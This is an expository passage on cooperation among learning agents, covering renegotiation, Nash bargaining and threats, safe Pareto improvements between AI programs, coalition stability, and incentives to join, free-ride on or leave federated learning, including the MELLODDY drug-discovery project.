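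Some games offer no such punishment. Farrell and Maskin give a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they choose the same action. Playing at random gives each player 1/3, while taking turns to win would give each 1/2. But neither player can hold the other's payoff down without also keeping its own low, so no renegotiation-proof equilibrium improves on 1/3. In other games, renegotiation-proofness limits how unequally players can divide the gains. In one of their examples, two firms compete on price, and each must get almost a third of the monopoly profit because a firm with a smaller share has too little to lose. *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) identifies an error in the proof of Farrell and Maskin's general result and repairs it under slightly more demanding conditions.

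Economists disagree about how far renegotiation undermines threats. Players might abandon a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium for a better one, but some games, including the one with price competition, have no equilibrium that meets a stronger condition ruling this out. Farrell and Maskin describe a proposal by Geir Asheim in which any player can insist at any time on returning to the original agreement. An offender may then be afraid to accept forgiveness, because the other player could cheat during the truce and then escape punishment by invoking the original agreement. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* calls finding a satisfactory treatment of renegotiation a longstanding challenge.

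These results are for two players. Farrell and Maskin say that their proofs extend to larger groups, but they doubt that their definitions suit them, because some members could renegotiate without the rest. In a group of three, a hospital doing penance might offer one of the others a private deal and leave the third to enforce the punishment alone.

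## Who sets the baseline and how it divides the gains

A baseline affects the terms of cooperation as well as the temptation to cheat. So far the two hospitals have mostly shared the gains equally because they were alike. If one does better alone than the other would, it can demand a larger share, which gives the other less reason to keep the agreement.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 can earn 10 per period between them by cooperating, and can divide it however they like. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash proposed that they choose the division that maximises the product of their gains,

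(x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂),

where x is an agent's share and b is its disagreement payoff, which is what it gets if they reach no agreement. Nash proved that only this rule has four properties. It leaves no gains unused, treats agents in identical positions alike, gives the same result whatever units each agent's payoffs are in, and keeps its choice when options it did not choose disappear.

In this example, the rule gives each agent its disagreement payoff plus half of what remains. If both disagreement payoffs are 0, each agent gets 5. If agent 1's is 4 and agent 2's is still 0, they divide the remaining 6 equally, so agent 1 gets 7 and agent 2 gets 3. With disagreement payoffs b₁ and b₂, agent 1 gets (10 + b₁ − b₂)/2, so it gains 0.5 each time its own disagreement payoff rises by 1 or agent 2's falls by 1.

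### When a better baseline earns a larger share

Economists have often used the value of an agent's best alternative as its disagreement payoff. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, call this naive. If agent 1 can get 4 only by breaking off the talks, its threat to leave is not credible when agent 2 offers 5. The alternative matters only if it is worth more than the share agent 1 would get anyway, and then agent 2 has to match it but need not offer more. In the experiment, this prediction performed well compared with the conventional one.

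| Value of agent 1's alternative | Split if agent 1 gets it while bargaining | Split if agent 1 gets it only by leaving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| 4 | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |
| 6 | 8, 2 | 6, 4 |

Which model fits a learning agent depends on what the agent earns while the talks continue. A hospital that runs its own trials during the talks is already collecting its baseline, so Nash's model fits. If it could join another network, but only by abandoning the talks for good, it has an exit. Most learning agents can probably run their baseline policies while they negotiate. Once they belong to a group like the one in CAOS, where leaving is permanent, the baseline works more like an exit.

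An exit can even hurt the agent that has it. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* considers a seller who does not know how much a buyer values a good. A buyer with a low valuation can reveal it by responding slowly, but has less room to delay if the seller can stop bargaining and sell on the open market. As a result, buyers with high valuations no longer always accept the seller's offer at once, which leaves the seller worse off.

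The division also affects which agent is more tempted to cheat. Suppose agent 1's baseline is worth 4 and agent 2's is worth 0, and that an agent that cheats gets 9 for one period and its baseline forever after. The no-cheating condition then gives these thresholds for the discount factor:

| Division | Lowest δ for agent 1 | Lowest δ for agent 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5, 5 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 7, 3 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
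| 6.14, 3.86 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

An equal split leaves agent 1 hard to deter, because it loses only 1 per period when cooperation ends. The 7–3 split makes agent 1 easier to deter but gives agent 2 so little that agent 2 becomes the more likely to cheat. The easiest division to sustain lies between the two, so agents that care about stability may not want to follow either bargaining model exactly.

### Investing in a baseline, or in a threat

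Under Nash's rule, agent 1 would give up almost 2 per period to raise its baseline from 0 to 4, even though it never uses the baseline while the two cooperate. Agent 2 has the same incentive. If both invest, each gets 5 again, minus its investment, and both are harder to deter from defecting. Cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.44 when both baselines are 0, but at least 0.80 when both are 4. An agent's baseline can also change without any investment of its own, for example when a competitor in a federated learning scheme improves.

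An agent can also claim more by making disagreement worse for the other. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends the bargaining theory to include threats. The agents first commit to what they will do if the talks fail. The resulting payoffs become the disagreement payoffs, and the agents divide the gains as before. An early version (Nash, 1950) derives the solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation as a non-cooperative game.

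Suppose both baselines are worth 4, so the split is 5–5. Agent 1 can commit to a harsher fallback that lowers agent 2's payoff by 3 and its own by 1. The disagreement payoffs are now 3 and 1, and the split is 6–4. Agent 1 gains because the harsher fallback hurts agent 2 more than it hurts agent 1. If agent 2 makes the same commitment, both disagreement payoffs fall to 0 and the split returns to 5–5, but a breakdown would now leave each agent with 0 instead of 4.

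Harsher fallbacks make cheating easier to deter, bringing the threshold in this example back down from 0.80 to 0.44. But this works only if the agents must carry out their threats. Once talks have failed, each agent would gain 1 by going back to its ordinary baseline, so the harsh fallback is not credible on its own, unlike reverting to a one-period equilibrium.

Commitments can also clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If neither can immediately verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before discovering that the demands are incompatible. Another paper from the same organisation, *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, notes that letting agents inspect each other's decision algorithms could make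 such aggressive commitments more credible, and so more attractive, but would also let agents verify cooperative commitments.

### When agents disagree about the baseline

So far, both agents have known what would happen without an agreement. But a game can have several equilibria, and each agent may prefer a different one as the baseline.

In the two-month drug trial, both hospitals gain from cooperating if they would otherwise learn alone. But if the baseline is the other equilibrium that Barnea and colleagues mention, in which one agent explores for everyone, the free rider gets more than cooperation offers. A hospital that expects to be the free rider would therefore refuse to cooperate. The hospitals need to agree on the baseline before they can agree on whether cooperation is an improvement.

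The game of Chicken shows how hard this can be. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) use a version in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* where each driver gets 3 if both swerve and −9 if both dare and crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. In two equilibria, one driver dares and the other swerves. In a third, each driver dares with probability 1/6 and has an expected payoff of about 2.67.

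Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver an expected payoff of 3. This is better than what they would get by randomising separately, but worse than what a driver would get by daring while the other swerves. If each expects to dare and the other to swerve, neither accepts the coin toss. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add that asking the drivers what they expect may not help, since each has a reason to claim it was going to dare.

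### Agents that punish each other over what is fair

Agents may also agree on the baseline but disagree on which cooperative outcome to aim for. Clifton and Riché's construction requires the people deploying the agents to agree on a welfare function beforehand. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when those people train their agents separately and choose different welfare functions.

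In their simplest example, two agents repeatedly choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert, and get nothing unless they choose the same one. Bach is worth 4 to agent 1 and 1 to agent 2, while Stravinsky is worth 2 to each. An agent that maximises the total payoff chooses Bach, for a total of 5 instead of 4. An agent that maximises the payoff of whoever is worse off chooses Stravinsky. Nash's product is highest if they toss a fair coin to pick the concert, which gives agent 1 an expected payoff of 3 and agent 2 an expected payoff of 1.5.

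Agents that disagree about baselines can also disagree about the target, because some versions of the egalitarian rule compare the agents' gains over their disagreement payoffs. If agent 1's disagreement payoff is 2 instead of 0, Stravinsky gives the agents gains of 0 and 2, while Bach gives them gains of 2 and 1, so the rule selects Bach instead of Stravinsky.

Threats make the disagreement worse. Suppose agent 1 aims for Bach, agent 2 aims for Stravinsky, and each responds to a deviation from its own target by permanently holding the other to its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff it can force on the other. Agent 1 does this by always choosing Bach, and agent 2 by always choosing Stravinsky, so both get 0 forever, although neither tried to cheat. Stastny and colleagues prove that such policies can leave both agents with no more than their minimax payoffs, even though each policy is part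 of an equilibrium when paired with a partner that has the same target.

The experiments used amTFT, an algorithm that learns a cooperative policy for a given welfare function and switches to a punishment policy when it detects defection. In one test, a red and a blue agent move around a grid with two kinds of coin. They can collect a "cooperation coin" only together, and it benefits one of them more than the other. Each agent can also collect a "disagreement coin" of its own colour by itself. The total payoff is highest if they collect only cooperation coins. A welfare function that also penalises inequality lets the agent that benefits less take a disagreement coin now and then, but a partner that maximises the total payoff may treat this as defection and punish it.

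Stastny and colleagues scored each pair from 0, for a complete failure to cooperate, to 1, for the best possible result by at least one of the two welfare functions:

| First agent's welfare function | Second agent: total payoff | Second agent: inequality-averse | Second agent: accepts either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total payoff | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
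| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Cooperation collapsed in only one of the two mismatched pairings, probably because the two roles are unequal. If the agent that benefits less is the one that maximises the total, it never takes a disagreement coin, so its partner has nothing to punish.

The last row and column show the proposed remedy, in which an agent accepts a set of welfare functions. Before punishing the other agent, it checks whether that agent is following another function in the set. If so, it picks again from the set instead of punishing. Making the first agent flexible raised the score of the failing pair from 0.12 to 0.91, and making only the second agent flexible raised it to 0.69. In the repeated concert game, the agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no function in common.

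But a flexible agent is easy to exploit. If it accepts either function and its partner accepts only one, they use the partner's choice. Each agent therefore has a reason to keep its set small, which brings back the original bargaining problem. Stastny and colleagues show that this trade-off is unavoidable. Agent 1 cannot get more than 2 from a partner that follows an equilibrium policy for Stravinsky, because if it could, it would have a reason to deviate from the supposed equilibrium.

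The problem can arise even when no one chooses a welfare function. Stastny and colleagues also tested LOLA, an algorithm in which each agent accounts for how its own changes will affect what the other learns. Separately trained LOLA agents cooperated reliably in the prisoner's dilemma. In the concert game, different training runs settled on different concerts, and agents from different runs often failed to coordinate.

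### Improvements that don't require agreement on the baseline

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) proposes a way around such disagreements. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents play that leaves everyone at least as well off as under their default policies, whatever those policies would have led to. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could tell their representatives to hold a lottery instead, with each country's chance of winning equal to its chance of winning the war.

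*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) applies the idea to programs that can read each other's code. For example, two people have AI assistants schedule a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the people don't meet and both get 0. Each assistant may insist on its own user's favourite slot because it expects the other to give in.

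The safe improvement wraps each default program in a renegotiation program, which checks whether the other program also renegotiates, works out what the two defaults would have done, and looks for a better outcome if they would have clashed. If both programs propose the same replacement, they play it. Otherwise they play their defaults. Replacing every clash with slot 3 raises each player's payoff from 0 to 1 in those cases and changes nothing when the defaults would have agreed.

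This is safe only if the defaults stay the same. Suppose the second assistant would have accepted slot 1. Once every clash leads to slot 3, it can insist on slot 2 at no risk, because the second person gets 1 either way. The first person then gets 1 instead of 3. By making conflict less harmful, the agents have weakened the threat that made the second assistant give way.

DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that agents might refuse an improvement to avoid losing bargaining power. They prove that each player can add renegotiation without lowering its expected payoff, assuming the other players will not respond more harshly to a renegotiating program than to its default. They leave open which plausible conditions would violate their assumptions.

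Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid the problem by changing all the payoffs in a way that preserves the incentives. They add a third action for the second driver in Chicken, "concede", which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never choose this because swerving is always better. But the extra payoff is useful if the drivers can make binding agreements and pay each other. They agree to play a token game, in which each writes down "dare" or "swerve", and what they write determines what they do and who pays whom:

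| Driver 1, driver 2 | Original payoffs | New payoffs | How they achieve them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Driver 2 concedes and driver 1 pays 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Driver 2 concedes and driver 1 pays 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Driver 2 concedes and driver 1 pays 4 |

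Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so every comparison between actions stays the same. In both games, a driver prefers to dare if it thinks the probability that the other will dare is below 1/6. The drivers should therefore play the token game as they would have played the original, and no outcome is worse for either of them. They don't need to agree on who would have swerved, but they do have to keep some risk of a crash, because removing it would make daring more attractive.

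This argument assumes that agents play two games the same way if only the scale of the payoffs differs. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this assumption formally. It is reasonable for ideal players, but a learning algorithm with a fixed step size may behave differently when all its rewards are halved.

The method also needs some unused gain. Without "concede", every outcome of Chicken except the crash already has the highest possible total, 6. Improving any of these outcomes for one driver would make the other worse off, and a rescaling that leaves them all unchanged leaves the crash unchanged too. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that agents can overcome this limit by selling an outside party a contract that depends on the result of the token game. With such contracts, safe improvements exist in almost any game whose total payoff is not constant.

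### Choosing among safe improvements

Agents may still disagree about which safe improvement to adopt, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call the selection problem. In the Chicken example, driver 1 could propose adding 2 to all of its own payoffs and leaving driver 2's unchanged. This is also a safe improvement and preserves the incentives, but driver 1 gets the whole gain. Driver 2 could propose the reverse.

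DiGiovanni and colleagues propose a partial solution. Each program announces a set of outcomes that it would accept instead of a clash, and can adjust that set depending on the other program. If the two sets overlap, a fixed rule selects an outcome from the overlap. In the scheduling game, each person gets at least 1 in any efficient outcome. An assistant therefore has little reason to reject an outcome that replaces a clash and gives the other side no more than 1. If both assistants reason this way, each person is sure to get at least 1.

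The proof also assumes that each agent is certain the other will not respond to this concession by withdrawing outcomes it would otherwise have accepted. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that no better guarantee is possible in general. When two agents divide 10, the result guarantees each agent only 0, because giving everything to the other agent is efficient.

### Groups that leave together

With three or more agents, several may do better by leaving together even if none would do better by leaving alone. Suppose three hospitals each earn nothing alone, any two can earn 6 together, and all three can earn 8. An equal split of the 8 gives each about 2.67, so every participation condition holds, but two hospitals that leave together can get 3 each. No other division prevents this, because giving every pair at least 6 would require a total of 9.

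A division is in the core if it uses up the group's total and gives every subgroup at least what that subgroup could earn by itself. For learning agents, Garrido-Merchán describes this as no subset preferring to train on its own. In the three-hospital example, the core is empty. The agents can then use the least core, which minimizes the largest gain any subgroup could get by leaving. For the hospitals, this is the equal split, which gives each pair about 0.67 less than it could earn by itself. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) uses the least core to decide how to credit creators whose work contributes to AI-generated content.

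K, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Creator Incentives in Recommender Systems*, show that the core can be nonempty when agents share a bandit problem. They define a group's value as minus the total regret of its members. As Barnea and colleagues point out, this work relies on binding agreements, so it covers whether agents would sign up but not whether they would cheat afterwards. The agents can also pay each other, which CAOS does not allow.

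Hospitals that share results each lose less to exploration because they can divide the trials among themselves. Suppose, for simplicity, that a hospital learning alone loses 12 cures to exploration, and that a group of any size also loses 12 in total. An equal split among three hospitals, with each losing 4, is in the core because any one or two of them would lose 12 in total by leaving. The core also contains the split in which one hospital bears the whole loss, since that hospital would do no better alone. Under CAOS, that hospital would leave, because members stay only if they strictly gain.

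K and colleagues prove that for identical agents with a fixed set of actions, the game is convex under mild conditions on the algorithm, meaning that an agent adds at least as much value to a larger group as to a smaller one. The core of a convex game always contains the Shapley value, which pays each agent the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the group could form. For agents that differ, they show that the core isn't empty but may not contain the Shapley value. They propose a payment rule based on regret that is always in the core and satisfies three of the four conditions that define the Shapley value. In experiments with film ratings data, the payments matched the Shapley value in some settings but not others.

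These results depend on every member benefiting from what the others learn. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) considers agents that work together on a single task, where an extra agent with the same skills as the others adds little. Adding such an agent therefore helps less as the group grows, so the game isn't convex and the usual proof of stability fails.

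The core also depends on what an agent can still observe after leaving. If a hospital could keep watching the others' choices, it might lose almost nothing by leaving, as in the copying result of Jung and colleagues. Each of the three hospitals would then refuse to bear more than a tiny share of the 12 lost cures, so the core would be empty.

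## Federated learning: joining only if the shared model beats training alone

Patient records are confidential, so hospitals often cannot exchange them. Federated learning lets hospitals train a shared model anyway. A server sends the current model to all participants, known as clients. Each client computes a change that makes the model fit its own data better, and sends back only that change. The server averages the changes, updates the model and starts the next round.

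A client's baseline policy is to train a model on its own data. The client meets the participation condition if the shared model serves it better than its own model would, by enough to make taking part worthwhile. It may still be tempted to train on only a little of its data, or to leave once the shared model is good enough for its purposes. If the clients sell competing products, each also has to consider how much the shared model will help its rivals.

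### Contributing too little

Zhang, Ma and Chen (2021), in *Enabling Long-Term Cooperation in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, treat this as a repeated game. Their clients are organisations such as banks or hospitals, whose data change every week or month, so they retrain the shared model each period. Client n has D data samples and decides how many of them, xₙ, to train on. Its cost for the period is

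ρₙ × (1/√(BG) + 1/G) + Eₙxₙ + Cₙ + p.

Here B is the total number of samples that all clients use, and G is the number of training rounds. The part in brackets estimates the model's remaining error, and ρₙ measures how much the client cares about that error. Eₙ is the cost of computing on one sample. The communication cost Cₙ and the server's fee p don't depend on how much the client contributes.

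Data from any client reduce the error for everyone, so each client would like the others to supply them. Setting the value of one more sample equal to its computing cost gives the total amount of data that client n is willing to help reach:

hₙ = (ρₙ²/(4GEₙ²))^(1/3).

If the others already supply this much, the client contributes nothing. In the one-period equilibrium, the clients that care most about accuracy, relative to their computing costs, train on all their data. Those that care least free-ride, and at most one client in between trains on part of its data.

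In one simulation, 200 clients have 10,000 samples each, and client n's concern for accuracy is proportional to n. Client 138 is willing to help reach a total of about 626,000 samples. The 62 higher-numbered clients contribute all their samples, 620,000 in total, so client 138 adds about 6,000. The other 137 clients would have been satisfied with a smaller total, so they do no training and still receive the model.

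The clients agree that as many free riders as possible will start contributing equal amounts of data, while the existing contributors continue as before. The agreement must leave every client with a lower cost than in the one-period equilibrium. If any client then uses less data than agreed, all clients revert to that equilibrium forever, which is Friedman's punishment. These strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium if every client's discount factor reaches the usual grim-trigger threshold, with costs in place of payoffs.

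With 200 clients, this arrangement reduces the number of free riders from 137 to 1. With 181 clients, it increases the data used by 82.3%, from 610,000 samples to 1,112,299. Each of the 119 newly recruited contributors uses 4,221 of its 10,000 samples. The limit comes from client 2, the recruit that cares least about accuracy. The formula gives these costs for it, in millionths of a yuan, leaving out the parts that do not depend on anyone's data:

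| Situation | Cost of model error | Cost of computing | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone cooperates | 148 | 42 | 190 |
| Client 2 free rides while the others cooperate | 148 | 0 | 148 |
| Everyone reverts to the one-period equilibrium | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Client 2 trains alone on all its data | 1,563 | 98 | 1,661 |

By cheating, client 2 gains about 42 now but loses about 10 in every later period, so it cooperates only if its discount factor is at least about 0.8. The simulation uses that same discount factor, so client 2 would cheat if the recruits had to contribute any more. In a version with 100 clients, the recruits use all their data once the discount factor reaches 0.87.

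The fallback here is much milder than training alone, because client 2 still receives a model that 61 other clients have trained. If the server instead refused to send the model to a client that cheated, client 2's threshold would fall from 0.8 to about 0.03. Exclusion seems feasible, since Zhang and colleagues already assume the server can verify what each client contributes.

The simulations cannot show whether organisations would respond to the threat. Zhang and colleagues calculate each client's choice from the theory, so the drop from 137 free riders to 1 only illustrates the theorem. They also assume that the clients have equally large and statistically similar datasets, know one another's contributions, and report truthfully how much they care about accuracy. A client could probably avoid contributing by claiming to care very little.

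The benefit is also small by the model's own measure. With 50 training rounds, 82% more data reduces the estimated error only from 0.02018 to 0.02013, because nearly all of the error comes from the term 1/G, which does not depend on the amount of data. Converting a large percentage of free riders therefore need not improve the shared model much.

### When the client with the most data has nothing to gain

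A threat to end cooperation has no effect on a client that gains nothing from cooperating. *Collaboration Equilibrium in Federated Learning* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2021) shows how one such client can break up a whole group. Suppose three hospitals have records from the same population. A has 100 records, B has those 100 and another 100, and C has all of B's records and 100 more. C can learn nothing from the others, so it trains alone. B can learn nothing from A, the only other hospital left, so it leaves too. A then has to train alone, although it would have gained a great deal from cooperating.

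A and B could pay C to stay, but Cui and colleagues study clients that get only a better model out of cooperating and cannot transfer this benefit to one another. Such clients may do best to split into smaller groups. A division into groups is a collaboration equilibrium if it satisfies two conditions:

- Inner agreement: if some members of a group split off, at least one of them ends up with a worse model.
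- Outer agreement: no set of clients could form a new group that gives all of them better models than they have now.

To find such a division, Cui and colleagues first work out which partners each client needs to get its best possible model. They then form a group from clients that depend on one another, directly or through other members, and need no one outside the group. The procedure repeats with the remaining clients, which may have to settle for second-best partners.

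In one experiment, two clients predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. One has over 30,000 records of people without doctorates, and the other has about 500 records of people with doctorates. Training together raises the small client's accuracy from 66.9% to 77.0% but lowers the large client's from 83.5% to 82.8%. The large client is therefore better off training alone, so in equilibrium the two clients do not cooperate.

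Cui and colleagues also used data from ten real hospitals to predict which intensive-care patients would die. They scored each hospital's model by how often it would rank a patient who died as being at higher risk than one who survived, so guessing scores 50 on average. Averaging their results over the ten hospitals gives:

| Arrangement | Average score | Hospitals that do worse than alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
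| Each hospital trains alone | 66.4 | – |
| All hospitals share one averaged model | 69.6 | 2 |
| Each hospital gets a model of its own, with help from any partners it needs | 75.9 | 0 |
| Collaboration equilibrium | 70.1 | 0 |

In the equilibrium, two hospitals form a pair, seven form another group, and a tiny clinic trains alone. The clinic would score 83.3 with the right partners instead of 70.0, but none of them would benefit from training with it. Allowing only cooperation that benefits every member of a group therefore gives up more than half of the possible improvement. The individual scores are rough, because five of the hospitals had only about 100 patients each, and few of those patients died.

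Whether clients choose to join also depends on how the server combines their updates. In an image recognition test, Cui and colleagues gave each of ten clients pictures from two of ten categories. Clients that trained alone reached 86% accuracy, while a single averaged model reached only 51%. When the clients trained together but each got a model suited to its own pictures, they reached 92% and all preferred to stay in one group.

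A client may not know whether it would gain from joint training until the training has taken place. Cui and colleagues suggest that the clients let an impartial body, such as an industry association, train the models and work out which clients benefit from which others. Under this proposal, every client has to take part once before it can tell whether it should cooperate.

### Leaving once the model is good enough

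A client that benefits from the shared model may still leave before the model is good enough for the others. Han, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Defections in Federated Learning*, assume that each client wants a model whose loss (its error on the client's own data) is at most ε. The client gains nothing from further improvement, and each additional round is a burden, so it leaves for good as soon as the loss falls to ε.

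The fallback cannot deter such a client, because the client already has the model it wanted and the server cannot take the model back. If the client needed a new model every month, as in the repeated game of Zhang and colleagues, the others could refuse to work with it next time. Han and colleagues study a single training process, so the others cannot punish the client this way.

A departure does no harm if every model that satisfies the remaining clients also satisfies the one that left. For example, a hospital that treats only adults can leave safely if the others need a model that works for both adults and children. Han and colleagues call a departure harmful if the final model fails some client even though another model would have satisfied them all. In one of their image recognition experiments, average accuracy peaked at about 46% before any clients left and fell to about 22% after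 some did.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows how this happens. Suppose a model consists of two numbers, x and y. Client 1's loss is y, and client 2's loss is x − y, with negative values counting as zero. Training starts at x = 2 and y = 1, where both losses are 1. Client 1's update lowers y, while client 2's update lowers x and raises y. When the server averages them, the changes to y cancel and only x falls. At x = 1, client 2's loss reaches 0 and it leaves. Client 1 then lowers y to 0, which raises client 2's loss back to 1, even though both clients would have had a loss of 0 at x = 0 and y = 0.

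Han and colleagues prove that every algorithm that gives all clients equal weight can fail in this way on some problem, whatever its starting point and step sizes. Their own algorithm, ADA-GD, treats clients differently when they are about to be satisfied. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It predicts which clients the next update might satisfy.
2. It combines the updates of the other clients only.
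3. It removes any part of the combined update that would change the loss of the nearly satisfied clients.

In the example, the server detects just before x reaches 1 that client 2 is close to leaving, and then lowers x and y by equal amounts. This keeps client 2's loss, x − y, just above the level at which it would leave, while client 1's loss continues to fall. Once both clients are nearly satisfied, the server stops and gives them the final model.

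ADA-GD, like CAOS, gives a client what it wants only after the client has done its share of the work, so neither method depends on a threat about later periods. Han and colleagues prove that no client leaves and that the final average loss is at most ε + 3δ, where δ is a safety margin. They tested the algorithm with two clients learning to distinguish two kinds of image. Under ordinary averaging, one client left after about 130 iterations and accuracy then fell considerably. Under ADA-GD, both stayed and the model kept improving.

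The proof needs strong assumptions. A model with no error for any client must exist, the loss functions must be convex (so training can't get stuck at a point that is only locally best), and no client's update may be a combination of the others'. The server also has to know each client's exact loss and how good a model it wants. A client that overstated its loss could be satisfied earlier than the server expects and leave. Han and colleagues give no limit on how long training takes, and each extra round gives clients another reason to leave.

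### When a better shared model helps a rival

Hospitals may be glad if other hospitals' models improve, but companies that compete for customers may not be. *Defection-Free Collaboration between Competitors in a Learning System* (Werner, Karimireddy and Jordan, 2024) therefore measures a client's payoff by its revenue instead of its model's accuracy. Its example is two makers of self-driving cars, one with mostly urban data and the other with mostly rural data. Combining their data would make both companies' cars safer, but it could also remove one company's market advantage.

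In their model, two firms sell access to models of different quality. Consumers differ in how much they value quality, and each buys the better model, the worse one or neither. Let w be the quality of the weaker firm's model and s that of the stronger firm's, both between 0 and 1. When both firms set their best prices, their revenues are

- ws(s − w)/(4s − w)² for the weaker firm;
- 4s²(s − w)/(4s − w)² for the stronger firm.

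Both formulas contain the difference s − w. If the two models are equally good, each firm can win all the customers by charging slightly less than the other, so they undercut each other until the price reaches zero.

Suppose the firms' models have qualities of 0.2 and 0.5 when each trains alone, and a model trained on both firms' data has a quality of 0.9. The formulas then give these revenues per 1,000 consumers:

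| Arrangement | Quality: weaker firm, stronger firm | Revenue: weaker firm | Revenue: stronger firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No sharing | 0.2, 0.5 | 9 | 93 |
| Both share everything | 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the stronger firm shares | 0.9, 0.5 | 135 | 19 |
| Only the weaker firm shares | 0.2, 0.9 | 11 | 196 |
| The stronger firm shares a limited amount | 0.38, 0.9 | 17 | 162 |

Full sharing is best for consumers but violates the participation condition for both firms. If only the stronger firm shares, the weaker one overtakes it. If only the weaker firm shares, both earn more because their products become less alike and they compete less on price, but the weaker firm gets very little of this gain.

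Werner and colleagues designed an algorithm that produces the last row of the table. In each round, the stronger firm first improves its model using both firms' data. The algorithm then calculates how much the weaker firm can improve without reducing the stronger firm's revenue below its level in the previous round, and the stronger firm helps it improve by that much. Neither firm's revenue falls in any round. The process ends at the Nash bargaining solution for the two firms' revenues unless the weaker firm's model starts out too good.

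The stronger firm must not improve too quickly. Each of its improvements lets the weaker firm improve too, but only up to a limit. If the stronger firm reaches 0.9 in a few large steps, the weaker firm may be unable to catch up later without reducing the stronger firm's revenue. In a test, Werner and colleagues gave each firm 1,000 images of handwritten digits, mostly low digits for one firm and mostly high digits for the other. Both firms' revenues rose, but the researchers calculated these revenues from the formulas rather than observing real customers.

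The algorithm meets the participation condition in every round, but this does not guarantee that it meets the no-cheating condition. In the example, the stronger firm earns 162 if it helps its rival as agreed, and 196 if it accepts the rival's help and gives nothing back. The weaker firm could threaten to stop sharing, but doing so would also cut its own revenue, from 11 when it shares and gets nothing back to 9 when neither firm shares. Werner and colleagues assume that both firms exchange information honestly. Without this assumption, the weaker firm would need a credible way to punish cheating, such as withholding later data.

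### A baseline that moves

Competition also makes a firm's baseline depend on what the other firm does. In the example, suppose the weaker firm improves from 0.2 to 0.38 on its own before cooperation begins. The stronger firm's revenue without cooperation falls from 93 to 46, although its model is as good as before. The agreement is still worth 162 to the stronger firm, so its gain from cooperating rises from 70 to 117. A rival's progress can thus make a firm more willing to cooperate and easier to deter from cheating.

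By contrast, if the stronger firm improves by itself and its quality rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the weaker firm's revenue without cooperation also rises, from 9 to 11. Neither firm can therefore calculate its participation condition once and rely on it afterwards.

Cooperation also changes the baseline that firms fall back to. When the two hospitals in a repeated prisoner's dilemma stop cooperating, each returns to its earlier payoff. But Werner and colleagues assume that firms that have trained together keep their current models if cooperation breaks down. Once the stronger firm has reached 0.9, it has nothing more to gain from its rival's data, so ending cooperation no longer punishes it. The threat becomes somewhat effective again only if models go out of date, as they do in Zhang and colleagues' game.

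### Ten drug companies compare the joint model with their own

Drug companies have strong reasons to keep their data from one another. According to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, they are often unwilling to share even data on failed compounds. Ten of them nevertheless trained a joint model in MELLODDY, a three-year project with European Union funding that ended in 2022. They wanted to predict how a compound would behave in laboratory tests from its chemical structure, such as whether it would act on a certain protein or be toxic.

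*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács et al., 2022) describes how the companies did this. All ten companies trained a common "trunk" of the model, which converts a chemical structure into a general description of the compound. Each company also trained a private "head" of the model, which uses this description to predict the results of the company's own tests. The companies never exchanged their heads, compounds or test results.

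For the baseline, each company trained a model on its own data with the same software used for the shared model. This isolates the effect of sharing, although a company may have had better models in house. The companies then compared the two models on compounds that were in neither model's training data. *Paper comment* (2023), a blog post by someone the project's leader once supervised, adds that they divided the compounds by chemical family, so that a model could not do well just because the test compounds were close relatives of those in its training data.

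*MELLODDY* (2022), the project's main scientific paper, reports that each of the ten companies improved on its own models. The companies used more than 2.6 billion measurements, covering over 21 million compounds and 40,000 tests. The gains were markedly larger for tests of safety and of how the body absorbs and processes a drug. Adding more data kept helping, but by less and less. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the official project report, also states that the joint models outperformed the single-company models for all ten companies.

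The average gains were modest. The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports 4% for models that sort compounds into categories and 2% for models that predict a number. These percentages measure progress towards a perfect score. If a 4% gain means closing 4% of the remaining gap, a company that scores 0.70 alone would score about 0.71 with the joint model.

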